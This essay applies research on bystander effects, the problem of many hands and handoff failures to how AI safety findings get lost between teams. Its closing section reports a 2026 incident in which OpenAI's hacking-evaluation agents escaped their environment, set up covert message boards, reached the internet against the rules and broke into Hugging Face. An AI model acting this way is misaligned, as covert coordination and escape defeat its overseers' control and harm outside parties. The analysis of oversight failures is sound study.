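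In an earlier working paper, *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, the same three researchers proposed that the feeling comes from controlling a thing, knowing it intimately, and investing oneself in it. They give the example of a gardener who comes to feel that a garden belongs to him after working it for long enough. Creating something is perhaps the most powerful way to invest oneself in it.

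When several teams handle a finding, knowledge of the problem, control over it and personal investment in it may be split among them, so that nobody has all three. The red-teamer who spent days constructing a forty-exchange conversation knows it better than anyone, but she cannot change the model. The executive who approves the release has the most control, but may know the problem only from one line of a summary. The engineer has some control and learns something about the problem, but he did not choose it and has others waiting.

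What the red-teamer feels she owns also matters. The theory most clearly predicts that she will think of the attack as hers, because she created it. She could be proud of the attack and present it at a conference, but take little interest in the repair that would stop it from working.

Strong feelings of ownership can also do harm. Pierce and colleagues suggest that a manager who has them may refuse to share information or decisions. In safety work, a training team that regards the model as its own could treat every finding as an insult, and a red-teamer could keep a promising line of attack to herself until she had perfected it. The working paper also proposes its ideas without testing them. Its claim about control fits Parker's results well, but it doesn't estimate how much any of the three sources contributes to feelings of ownership.

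### When other people could act

The evidence so far concerns people who feel more responsible because others depend on them. People may feel less responsible when others could act instead. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and the classic demonstration is an experiment that Darley and Latané (1968) reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*.

Students in New York each sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other students they heard were recordings. One of them said he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Some participants believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four other students could too. Participants could not hear how anyone else responded, so they did not know whether help was already on its way.

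Of the participants who thought they were alone with the victim, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought there was one other bystander, and to 31% among those who thought there were four others. Those who had not gone for help were often visibly nervous and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were probably torn about whether to act rather than indifferent. The samples were small, with only 13 participants in the largest group size, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

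The percentages give the chance that a particular person helps, but the victim needs only one person to help, so they don't show that a victim is safer with one bystander than with five. If the bystanders decide independently, the chance that nobody helps is the chance that a given bystander doesn't help, raised to the power of the number of bystanders.

| Number of bystanders | Chance that a given bystander helps | Chance that nobody helps | Chance that at least one helps |
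|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | .15 = 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | .38 × .38 = 14% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | .69⁵ = 16% | 84% |

The victim's chance of getting help is almost the same in all three cases. Darley and Latané did not observe the figures in the last column, because each session had only one real participant. The figures assume that bystanders act independently. Even so, they show that five teams can each feel much less responsible for a finding without making it more likely that all five ignore it.

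### What it takes for nobody to act

Diffusion of responsibility leaves a problem unattended only if the teams' decisions are linked. For instance, every team may see an entry in an issue tracker and wrongly conclude that somebody else has acted.

Suppose five teams see every finding, and each acts on 31% of them, as in the seizure experiment. Now suppose that for 60% of findings, somebody already appears to be handling the problem, and each team has only a 5% chance of acting. For the other 40%, nobody appears to be handling it, and each team has a 70% chance. The average is still 31%, since .60 × .05 + .40 × .70 = .31. But the chance that at least one team acts on a finding falls from 84% to about 53%, and to only 23% for findings that look handled, because the teams are now all likely to be wrong about the same findings.

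The arithmetic also assumes that one person's action is enough. That was true in the experiment, where a participant only had to tell the experimenter. After the red-teamer discovers the long-conversation weakness, somebody still has to rate it, assign it, fix it and re-test the model, so several teams might report the same weakness without anyone fixing it. If each of these four steps independently has an 85% chance of happening in time, the chance that all four do is .85⁴, or 52%.

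Delay makes this problem worse. In the seizure experiment, some participants in the larger groups went for help only after the seizure had ended. Similarly, a safety team that waits to see whether another team has taken on a finding may eventually act on it, but the model could be released first.

### From strangers in an emergency to teams with assigned roles

Later research suggests that the bystander effect is weaker and more dependent on circumstances than it appeared in the original experiment. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer et al., 2011) combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. People were less likely to help when others were present, but the average effect was fairly modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise them more quickly as real. It was also weaker when the bystanders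 knew each other.

*Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa to examine how often victims receive help. At least one bystander did something to help in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. This is compatible with diffusion of responsibility, because each person can become less likely to help while the chance that at least one of them helps rises.

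Street fights are an easy case, though, because everyone can see the fight and whether anybody has stepped in. A known weakness in a model is more like the seizure heard over the intercom, because each team usually sees the problem without seeing what the others are doing about it. The weakness also looks much less urgent than a fight. But the teams are colleagues who have weeks to ask one another, and a single message would correct a false assumption. The meta-analysis therefore gives some reasons to expect a stronger effect among AI safety teams than among strangers and other reasons to expect a weaker one, but it cannot show which matter more.

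The larger difference from the intercom experiment is that people on these teams have assigned roles. None of the students on the intercom had more of a duty to get help than the others. A red-teamer has a clear duty to report what she finds, and she will probably do so however many other people could. Diffusion of responsibility is more likely for work that is in no one's job description, such as checking in the last week before release that a repair has worked. Roles can make diffusion worse for such work, as when the training team and the safeguards team each leave the repair to the other.

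This also explains how findings about interdependence and findings about bystanders can both apply to the same person. The engineers need the red-teamer to explain her attack, and she is hard to replace in that role. But once the finding is in the tracker, she is only one of many people who could ask why nobody has fixed it. She may willingly spend an afternoon helping an engineer reproduce the fault but never ask whether he fixed it.

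The closest workplace evidence comes from *The Voice Bystander Effect* (Hussain, Shu, Tangirala and Ekkirala, 2019), which used a survey at a large company and two experiments to study when employees raise problems with their managers. Employees were less likely to raise a problem when they believed their colleagues also knew about it. The effect was stronger when those colleagues had good relationships with the manager, presumably because they seemed more likely to mention the problem. At an AI developer, a junior evaluator might keep quiet about a weakness because a senior researcher who speaks to the head of safety every week has seen it too.

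These results show that diffusion occurs among colleagues as well as strangers. However, they concern each employee's willingness to speak, so the arithmetic of the seizure experiment also applies here. A manager with twenty reluctant employees may still hear about the problem from one of them. The results also don't cover what happens after the manager hears about it. A direct test would compare how many findings a developer fixes before release when only one team can see them and when five can.

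## The problem of many hands: when nobody can fairly be blamed

The *problem of many hands* is that when many people each contribute a little to a harm, perhaps none of them deserves the blame for it. Diffusion of responsibility is a different problem, because it concerns how responsible people feel. A red-teamer who feels little responsibility for an unrepaired weakness may be right, or she may be mistaken, in which case her colleagues could fairly blame her for ignoring it.

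The term "problem of many hands" comes from political theory. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, pointed out that many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions in many ways, which makes it difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or the government as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and did so willingly, and then to examine the excuses they gave.

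*The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) instead defines the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility, using climate change as an example. A later book, *Moral responsibility and the problem of many hands* (van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, 2015), defines it more exactly, in a passage quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold the group morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any of its members responsible.

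On Thompson's account, somebody may well be to blame but hard to identify, so a company would benefit from better records of who saw a finding. On the later definition, even perfect records would not identify anyone to blame.

### Four barriers to accountability in software

Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* applied the problem of many hands to computing and described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits those barriers for machine learning. The last column below gives invented examples of what people at the AI developer might say after the June injury.

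| Barrier | How it weakens accountability | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contribute that it is unclear who is to blame | "Another team had that finding" |
| Bugs | People treat software errors as inevitable | "Every model fails sometimes" |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine instead of those who built or ran it | "The model chose to comply" |
| Ownership without liability | Companies claim property rights in software but disclaim responsibility for harm | "The user accepted our terms" |

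The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* connects this well-known case to the same four barriers and notes that the US regulator later changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

Machine learning involves even more people. In the process that Cooper and colleagues describe, some people define the task and choose the data, others choose the type of model, and others train many versions and pick the best. Another group monitors the model after release. Bias in the data can grow as later groups make their choices, so the harm may not have a single source. Many developers also start from a model that another company trained, which many people helped to build.

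The excuse about bugs also becomes more plausible, because people expect statistical systems to make some mistakes. If a skin cancer detector is 94% accurate, its developers can describe each missed tumour as one of the expected errors. A safety team could say that its model refuses 99% of forbidden requests and that the injured user's request was in the other 1%. That is a poor excuse for the long-conversation weakness, because the company had the red-teamer's record of a particular conversation that produced the failure, which is much more specific than an error rate.

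Cooper and colleagues do not think the barriers are permanent. They consider tracing a harm back through reused models a solvable technical problem. They also point out that researchers could have accepted unfair discrimination as an unavoidable property of machine learning, but instead came to expect developers to correct it.

### Engineers who think it is someone else's job

People who build AI systems often place responsibility on others. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and others from companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought preventing it was the job of someone outside their team.

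One engineer built machine translation demonstrations from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he used, because other people had built it. He did not think biased translations were his job either, because the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Another participant, who researched how customers used the product, thought he might be better placed than an engineer to complete an ethics assessment, but he did not do it because, he said, "it was not my role".

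Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to *modularity*, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that engineers can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but the two researchers argue in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that it also breaks up the knowledge people need to think about harm.

Some participants did take responsibility for effects outside their own part of the work. One engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and worried that the software would penalise them for resting. She may have been the only person to inspect the videos. Nobody on her team wanted the project, and they gave it low priority until the client withdrew. Her story suggests that seeing the people who might be harmed can influence whether someone takes responsibility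 more than their job description does.

These interviews are better evidence about suppliers than about teams within one developer. Widder and Nafus focused mainly on engineers who work at a distance from the customer, and contrast these engineers with the largest companies, which build and deploy their own systems. The interviews also show where engineers think responsibility lies, and the engineers could be wrong. *No One to Blame* (2026) cites both Widder and Nafus and Cooper and colleagues for the claim that shared responsibility inside an organisation dilutes accountability until no single person is answerable. An engineer's belief that bias is the client's problem does not establish that claim. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) concludes more carefully from the interviews that modularity *can* diffuse responsibility.

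### The argument that nobody is to blame

Whether anyone deserves blame depends on what blame requires. The argument that a divided company can cause serious harm with nobody to blame has four premises.

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she contributed to it, could have known that it might happen, could have acted otherwise, and did something wrong.
2. When a company divides the work, a different one of these conditions can fail for each person who took part.
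3. Nobody else, inside or outside the company, meets all the conditions.
4. Only individual people can be to blame.

If all four are true, a serious harm may leave no one to blame. Philosophers call this a *responsibility void* or a *responsibility gap*.

The conditions in the first premise follow van de Poel and colleagues, and other philosophers use similar ones. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) hold a person responsible only if she can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, she causally contributed to the outcome, and she had a reasonable way to avoid contributing. They do not add wrongdoing as a separate condition, since a person can also be responsible for something good.

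Braham and van Hees count an action as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. This test is useful when several people do the same thing. Suppose three managers approve a release that needs only two approvals. Any two of the approvals form such a set, so all three managers contributed. On a simpler test, none of them caused the release, because it would have happened without any one of them. The number of people involved is therefore not much of an excuse in itself.

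The other conditions are easier to defeat. Suppose that three people handled the long-conversation weakness before the company released the model in May.

| Person | What they did | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Ran the approved test, which had only short conversations, and reported a good score | She could not have known, because she had no access to the red team's findings |
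| Red-teamer | Reported the weakness in March with the whole conversation | She could not have acted otherwise in any way that mattered, because she could neither change the model nor delay the release |
| Release manager | Read "open, under review" in a summary and approved the release | He did nothing wrong by the company's rules, which stopped a release only for findings rated Critical, and this one had a lower rating |

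If one person had run the test, found the weakness and approved the release, she would have none of these excuses. She would have known about the weakness, been able to stop the release, and acted wrongly by approving it.

For nobody to be fairly blamed, everyone involved must have a valid excuse, which becomes less likely as more people take part unless their excuses also get better. If each person independently has an 80% chance of a valid excuse, the chance that they all have one is 51% with three people (0.8³) but only 11% with ten (0.8¹⁰). Dividing the work usually does give people better excuses, because each person then knows less and controls less. The excuses are also unlikely to be independent, since one misleading summary can excuse everybody who relied on it.

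Even if nobody can fairly be blamed for a safety failure, someone can still be accountable for it. Cooper and colleagues note that some people are accountable because of their position or their ability to give an explanation, even though they did not directly cause the harm. A company can assign this accountability in advance, for instance by naming one person to answer for each release.

### A release that no reviewer supports

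The evaluator and the red-teamer had excuses because one lacked information and the other lacked power. A voting example shows that something similar can happen even when everyone has both.

Suppose a company releases a model only if its tests cover the main dangers, its engineers have fixed the serious weaknesses they know of, and its monitoring would catch misuse quickly. Three reviewers vote on each condition, and each has doubts about the area they know best.

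| Reviewer | Tests cover the dangers | Serious weaknesses fixed | Monitoring would catch misuse | All three hold, so release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of evaluation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Head of red-teaming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Head of monitoring | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

If the company counts the votes on each condition separately, all three pass and it releases the model, even though every reviewer would say no if asked whether to release it. They all voted honestly and followed the rules. If people are to blame only for decisions they supported, none of the reviewers is to blame for the release.

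List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) gives the same example with three judges deciding a contract case. It builds on his work with the philosopher Philip Pettit. They showed more generally that a group deciding several logically connected questions must sometimes go against most of its members on at least one question to stay consistent.

List concludes that an organised group can hold a view none of its members holds, and that some groups are agents in their own right. He also argues that social scientists cannot explain what companies and states do without describing them as having beliefs and goals, which is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think they really have them. If such a *group agent* does something wrong, its responsibility need not divide neatly among its members.

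The pattern in the table would be rare if reviewers' doubts were random. For every condition to pass while every reviewer rejects the release, each reviewer must vote no exactly once, each on a different condition. This can happen in six ways. If every vote is independent and has the same chance *p* of being a yes, the chance of this happening is 6*p*⁶(1 − *p*)³, which peaks at about 2% when *p* is two thirds.

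Specialists' doubts, however, tend to concentrate in their own areas. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of accepting the condition in their own area and a 90% chance of accepting each of the others, the chance of the pattern rises to about 12%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how dividing safety work by speciality could make the problem more common, because the people who know most about each weakness are outvoted by colleagues who know less about it.

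### Whether the reviewers could have stopped the release

Braham and van Hees attack the second premise because they reject the conclusion that the reviewers are blameless. They had already called such claims about shortfalls in individual responsibility "too quick" in an early draft of other work, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009). On their account, a voter is responsible if she contributed to an outcome and had a reasonable way to avoid contributing. The head of red-teaming had such a way, because she thought the release was unsafe and could have voted no on monitoring as well. Monitoring would then have failed by 2–1, and the company would not have released the model. Either of the other reviewers could have done the same.

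That would have required her to misreport her opinion. Braham and van Hees think that voting this way can be reasonable, and that a void appears only if morality forbids it. This is less convincing for a safety review than for an ordinary committee, because the company needs honest opinions about each condition. But she could have voted honestly and then told the others that she did not believe all the conditions held. If all three had done so, they would have found that they agreed. So the objection succeeds against the voting example unless the company kept the reviewers from discussing the result.

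It works less well outside committees, as Braham and van Hees accept. They describe two friends who arranged to meet but forgot to agree on a place. Each friend picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Braham and van Hees think neither friend is responsible, because neither had a choice that was less likely to fail. Two AI safety teams could similarly each leave a repair to the other. But the teams could send a message, and one might also ask why the friends forgot to agree on a place.

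Braham and van Hees also prove that if a procedure always leaves at least one person responsible for every feature of the outcome, and always makes the responsible people responsible for the same features, then one person must be able to force any outcome, whatever the others do. A company that does not want to give anyone this much power must accept either occasional voids or *fragmentation*, in which different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome.

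In one illustration of fragmentation, a hiring committee's votes are tied between Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair chooses Ben. Alice and Ben are both social choice theorists, so a member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the job going to a social choice theorist, but not for it going to a man.

After the June injury, the evaluator might likewise be responsible for the missing long conversations and the release manager for accepting an open finding. This is messier than blaming one person, but it leaves no void. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar division of responsibility among companies, based on each one's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The theorem has limited bearing on practice because it shows only that a void or fragmentation can occur in some possible course of events, not how often this happens.

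### The duty to find out

The evaluator's excuse was that she did not know about the weakness. The first premise requires only that she *could* have known, and List similarly counts people as informed if they had reasonable access to the information. An evaluator who knew that her test included only short conversations could have asked the red team whether longer ones caused trouble. If asking was part of doing her job properly, her ignorance is her own fault and does not excuse her.

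This is also an objection to the second premise, and it applies most strongly to the release manager. He had the power to stop the release and had read that a finding was open. Even with forty open findings, he could have asked which might lead to an injury. The company's rule required him to stop a release in some cases but did not forbid him to stop one in others.

The duty to find out has limits. Philosophers disagree about whether a person is responsible for consequences she did not foresee, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains. Van de Poel and Sand also point out that some risks of new technology are impossible to discover in advance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives the example of risks from interactions between several companies' products, which may not appear until someone uses the products together. Two teams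 in one company could create a similar risk if each changed its own part safely but nobody tested the combination.

A recurring failure is different because somebody has already discovered it. Whether the evaluator could have known about it depends on how easily she could have learned what her colleagues knew. If she only had to send one message, "I did not know" is a weak excuse. If the company restricted access to the findings and the red team could not discuss them, her excuse is good, and the next question is who set those restrictions.

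### Whoever divided the work

The third premise leaves out the people who decided that the evaluator could not see the red team's findings, that the red-teamer could not delay a release, and that only Critical findings would stop one. List distinguishes three kinds of role in which individuals can be responsible for what a group does: carrying out its decisions, authorising them as directors or owners do, and designing the organisation. The executive who divided the safety work may be to blame for a system that could not deal with the long-conversation weakness, even if they had never heard of it.

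For that to be true, the executive must also meet the conditions for blame. Dividing the work is not wrong in itself, and an executive may have had good reasons for restricting access to findings, such as keeping test questions out of the training data. The executive may not have been able to foresee the first time a known weakness got through, but that excuse no longer applies after the June injury. If the executive keeps the arrangement and the next model injures someone in the same way, the executive knew of the danger, could have changed the arrangement and chose not to. Voids should therefore be rarer for recurring failures than for first ones.

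The objection fails when no identifiable person designed the division of work. A company may have arrived at it through years of reorganisations, each reasonable by itself, under executives who have since left. The problem of many hands then applies to the design too. Even so, someone at the company now usually has the authority to change the division, and can fairly be blamed for not changing it after a warning.

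### Blaming the company

The fourth premise rules out blaming the company itself. List rejects it, and his main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was extremely sloppy about safety at every level. But nobody was held legally responsible to an extent that matched the harm, because the law required a liable individual.

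List argues that a group is responsible only if it can make moral judgements and act on them, has access to the information it needs, and has control over its choices. A company with a board and procedures for weighing risks can meet these conditions, but a crowd of pedestrians cannot. List accepts that some harms are nobody's fault, as when pedestrians in a town centre unexpectedly cause a stampede, and does not argue that the company must be responsible simply because somebody ought to be.

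By this test, dividing the work excuses the company much less than it excuses its staff. The company contributed to the injury, had the red-teamer's finding in its own records, and could have delayed the release through its release manager. It did wrong by having no reliable way to get the finding to someone who would act on it.

The objection succeeds for an organised developer if List is right about group agents, but it creates a problem of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* raises the question of how to blame a group without being unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm. A fine could cost the evaluator her bonus when the executive who designed the system has already moved to a competitor. This is close to Thompson's worry about collective responsibility.

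The law can sometimes avoid the question of blame through *strict liability*, which requires a company to compensate people it harms even if they cannot show that it was at fault. Cooper and colleagues favour this for a range of harms involving many hands, because it moves the cost from victims to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. The threat of liability gives the company a reason to fix its procedures, but its managers still have to work out which one failed.

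List goes further and suggests licensing powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they can show that they are fit to be held responsible. An AI developer might then have to show, before releasing a model, that a red-teamer's finding would reach someone able to stop the release.

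## Handoffs: how warnings get lost between teams

A finding may pass through several people before it reaches someone who can stop a release. At each handoff, people can lose the finding, misunderstand it, or leave no one responsible for the next step.

| What the handoff loses | How it could happen to the long-conversation weakness |
|---|---|
| Information | The summary mentions that the model "sometimes complies with forbidden requests" and leaves out that this happens late in long conversations |
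| Meaning | The engineers read the whole conversation but take it for a curiosity, while the red-teamer knows that any patient user could reproduce it |
| Ownership of the next step | The engineers understand the danger and assume that the safeguards team is building a filter |

Lost information is the easiest of these to detect, because anyone can compare the summary with the original. Lost meaning is harder to detect, because the recipient has the full text but not the background that made it alarming. When ownership is lost, everyone may still know about and understand the problem, so checking the documents would reveal nothing wrong.

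### How small losses add up

The key caveat about the invented finding is that the weakness appears only in long conversations. If this caveat is lost, the engineers might fix the wrong thing and the re-testers might run short tests that the model passes. If each handoff has a 90% chance of preserving the caveat, it has a 66% chance of surviving four handoffs. If each has a 95% chance, that rises to 81%. The invented finding goes through five handoffs to reach whoever decides on release, which lowers the figures to 59% and 77%.

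The 59% figure assumes that the losses are independent and that nobody recovers a lost caveat, and both assumptions can fail. If the company's reporting form has no space for the length of the conversation, the caveat may disappear almost every time. A release manager can also recover a lost caveat by opening the red-teamer's original record. If he does this half the time, the chance that he knows about the caveat rises from 59% to about 80%, slightly more than if the company improved all five handoffs from 90% to 95%. Direct access to the original record can therefore help more than careful summaries, if people use it.

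### Why companies neglect the connections between teams

In *Coordination Neglect*, Heath and Staudenmayer (2000) drew on psychological experiments and studies of companies to argue that people generally neglect coordination when they organise work. Managers tend to focus on dividing a task and improving each part, and think less about how to put the parts back together. When they do try to coordinate, they communicate too little and underestimate how much specialists need to translate for one another.

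An AI developer that worries about safety might hire ten more red-teamers. They would find more weaknesses, but the engineers would have no more time to hear about them, which would put more strain on the handoff between the two teams.

A 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, a psychology student at Stanford, shows why people communicate too little. She asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs while listeners tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half the songs, but the listeners recognised only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only the taps. A red-teamer who has spent days on an attack may similarly think a two-line summary conveys why it matters.

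*The Team Scaling Fallacy* (Staats, Milkman and Fox, 2012) found that people also underestimate how much adding colleagues slows a team down. Teams of two took 36 minutes on average to build a Lego figure and teams of four took 52, but the larger teams underestimated the time they would need by more. These were short tasks for people who had not worked together before, whereas teams at a developer have months to learn each other's habits. The experiments make coordination neglect plausible, but they don't measure how often it causes a company to lose a warning.

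### Structural secrecy

A company can also lose warnings through carefully designed procedures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew. She used the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organisation's structure, rules and specialisation keep people from knowing or understanding what their colleagues know, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

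*Challenger* broke apart because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, advised NASA managers on a conference call not to launch in such cold. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk privately and came back recommending that the launch go ahead. Some engineers still disagreed, but they said nothing when the call resumed, and participants at other sites could not see them. The NASA managers on the call did not mention the dispute to the senior officials who gave the final approval. Vaughan argues that these managers were following the rules, which did not require them to report a matter they had settled at their own level.

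The hypothetical release manager also followed a rule when he approved a release with a finding rated below Critical. In both cases, the rule determines which problems people are expected to report to senior staff, and therefore which ones senior staff never hear about.

More paperwork may not help. NASA's launch reviews produced enormous amounts of it, and Vaughan describes how engineers condensed their analyses at each level of review until the top officials saw only a brief summary. People with too much to read rely on summaries and on other people's signatures. Her book covers only one decision, but it is unusually thorough, and the investigators of the 2003 *Columbia* disaster used it.

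### The collusion of anonymity

Michael Balint, a psychoanalyst who ran discussion groups for family doctors in London, described how a problem can end up with no owner even when everyone works carefully. In *The Doctor, His Patient and the Illness* (1957), he discussed patients with puzzling complaints whose doctors sent them from one specialist to another. Each specialist ruled out the diseases in their own field and sent the patient on. Together, the doctors made important decisions about the patient, but none felt fully responsible for them. Balint called this the *collusion of anonymity*.

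Balint called it a collusion because it suits the doctors, none of whom has to make a difficult decision alone or refuse to help. The family doctor remains in charge in theory, but he thought family doctors tended to defer to specialists as pupils do to teachers.

Teams can pass a safety finding back and forth in the same way. The training team reports that the problem needs a filter, because more training would make the model refuse too many harmless requests. The safeguards team reports that it needs more training, because a filter cannot reliably judge a forty-exchange conversation. Both may be right. Unlike the bystanders in the seizure experiment, both teams have acted, and the issue tracker records their work, which makes it harder to see that nobody is trying to solve the whole problem.

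Balint worked from doctors' accounts of their own cases, so he could not estimate how common this was. Not every referral leads to it. A specialist who treats the patient, or a family doctor who insists on a decision, can end the cycle.

### What happened when hospitals improved their handoffs

Hospitals have tested a remedy for bad handoffs more thoroughly than any other kind of organisation. Doctors finishing a shift hand their patients over to colleagues who may never have met those patients, and forgetting to mention a detail can lead to an injury within hours.

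The best-known remedy is I-PASS, an acronym for the elements a handoff should include. These elements match the three kinds of loss well.

| Element | What the doctor does | Loss it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| **I**llness severity | States how sick the patient is | Meaning |
| **P**atient summary | Describes the case and the treatment so far | Information |
| **A**ction list | Lists what needs doing, by when and by whom | Ownership of the next step |
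| **S**ituation awareness and contingency planning | Explains what might go wrong and what to do then | Meaning |
| **S**ynthesis by receiver | The receiving doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | All three |

Starmer, Spector, Srivastava and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested it with trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. Besides the list, the hospitals gave trainees a workshop, role-play practice in handoffs and a computer course. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback, and each hospital ran a publicity campaign to change habits.

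The researchers compared six months before the programme with six months after it, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The main weakness is the before-and-after design. No group of hospitals went without the programme over the same period, so something else might have caused the improvement, such as other safety work or staff taking more care because researchers were watching. The researchers compared the same months in different years, which rules out seasonal effects. Harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed (3.0 per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after). If patients had been less sick in general, or the researchers had looked for harm less thoroughly, that figure should have fallen too.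 Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals also introduced everything together, so nobody can separate the list's effect from that of the training and feedback.

Later studies are encouraging on the whole, but their evidence is weaker or their results more mixed. A follow-up at 32 hospitals, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023), found that harm related to handoffs fell by 47%, but it relied on trainees' own reports of harm. Khan and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to conversations with patients' families at seven hospitals, where harmful errors fell by 38% but the total number of errors did not change. Parent and colleagues (2018) tested a similar programme in a randomised trial in eight intensive care units. Doctors were less often unprepared for their shifts, but patients did not leave intensive care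 or come off ventilators any sooner.

An AI developer could easily copy the method. The red-teamer would tell the engineer how serious the weakness is, describe the conversation, agree with the engineer on who does what by when, and warn that a fix might work for forty exchanges and fail at sixty. The engineer would then explain the problem back to the red-teamer. This last step takes little effort and would probably catch many misunderstandings that go unnoticed with a written ticket.

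The evidence transfers less well to ownership. When a night doctor takes over a ward, everyone knows she is now responsible for the patients, so the handoff only has to give her the information she needs to care for them. At an AI developer, the engineers, the safeguards team and the release manager may all receive the same finding without any of them taking responsibility for it. I-PASS improves handoffs to a known recipient, so a company that hasn't decided who is responsible for a finding would have to do that first.

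### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report about the incident on 26 August, along with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in, the first more than six weeks earlier. The dates in the table come from the technical report.

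| Date | Who saw it | What they saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team that OpenAI does not name | An agent was using an unauthorised message board, and agents had reached the internet against the rules | OpenAI does not describe any response |
| 27 June | On-call response staff | Agents in a hacking evaluation were using the message board and moving through the internal network | The staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
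| 5–6 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal server | Responders took the server offline, closed the weaknesses they knew of and brought a rebuilt server into use |
| 7 July | OpenAI does not say who approved the restart | The repairs were in place | Hacking evaluations resumed |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

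OpenAI lost information between 27 June and 5 July. The on-call staff had identified the message board, but a week later, according to the company, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of its existence or significance. WIRED reported that OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". The information was apparently lost within the response organisation itself, so the division between evaluation, red-teaming and release cannot fully explain the loss.

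The late-May observation may have been lost between teams, but too little is public to be sure. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the people who saw the agents reach the internet reported it, to whom, or whether they had the power to stop the work. WIRED asked why staff who knew about the message board had apparently not told Stuckey and other executives. A spokesperson said only that, in hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier, and that it was working on improvements.

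The on-call staff seem to have missed the significance of the warning on 27 June. They had the essential facts and still thought the evaluation could continue. OpenAI has not published their reasons, but a security alert may be easy to dismiss during a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to be hacking something. An alignment researcher, who studies whether models pursue the goals people intend, might have been more worried that agents that were supposed to work separately had started to cooperate.

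The July repair shows how a problem can return when leaders don't understand it. Responders dealt with a security fault, which OpenAI also reported to the maker of the software. OpenAI says rebuilding the server cleared the message board only as a side effect. Leaders who did not know about the message board had no reason to ask why the agents had built it or whether they could build another. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but the agents had a new message board within two days of the rebuild.

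Even after Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not immediately connect it with its own agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Each company held part of the explanation, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after another internal alert and an exchange of evidence with Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's plan to centralise its response

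OpenAI's own remedy suggests that it recognises all three kinds of loss. Its technical report explains that the behaviour of AI agents may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take expertise from alignment, safety, security and training teams. OpenAI therefore plans to centralise its incident response and make four changes:

- Define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and how severe each one is.
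- Set out how a warning travels from an automated monitor or an employee to the people who assess it.
- Specify which teams must take part in the response.
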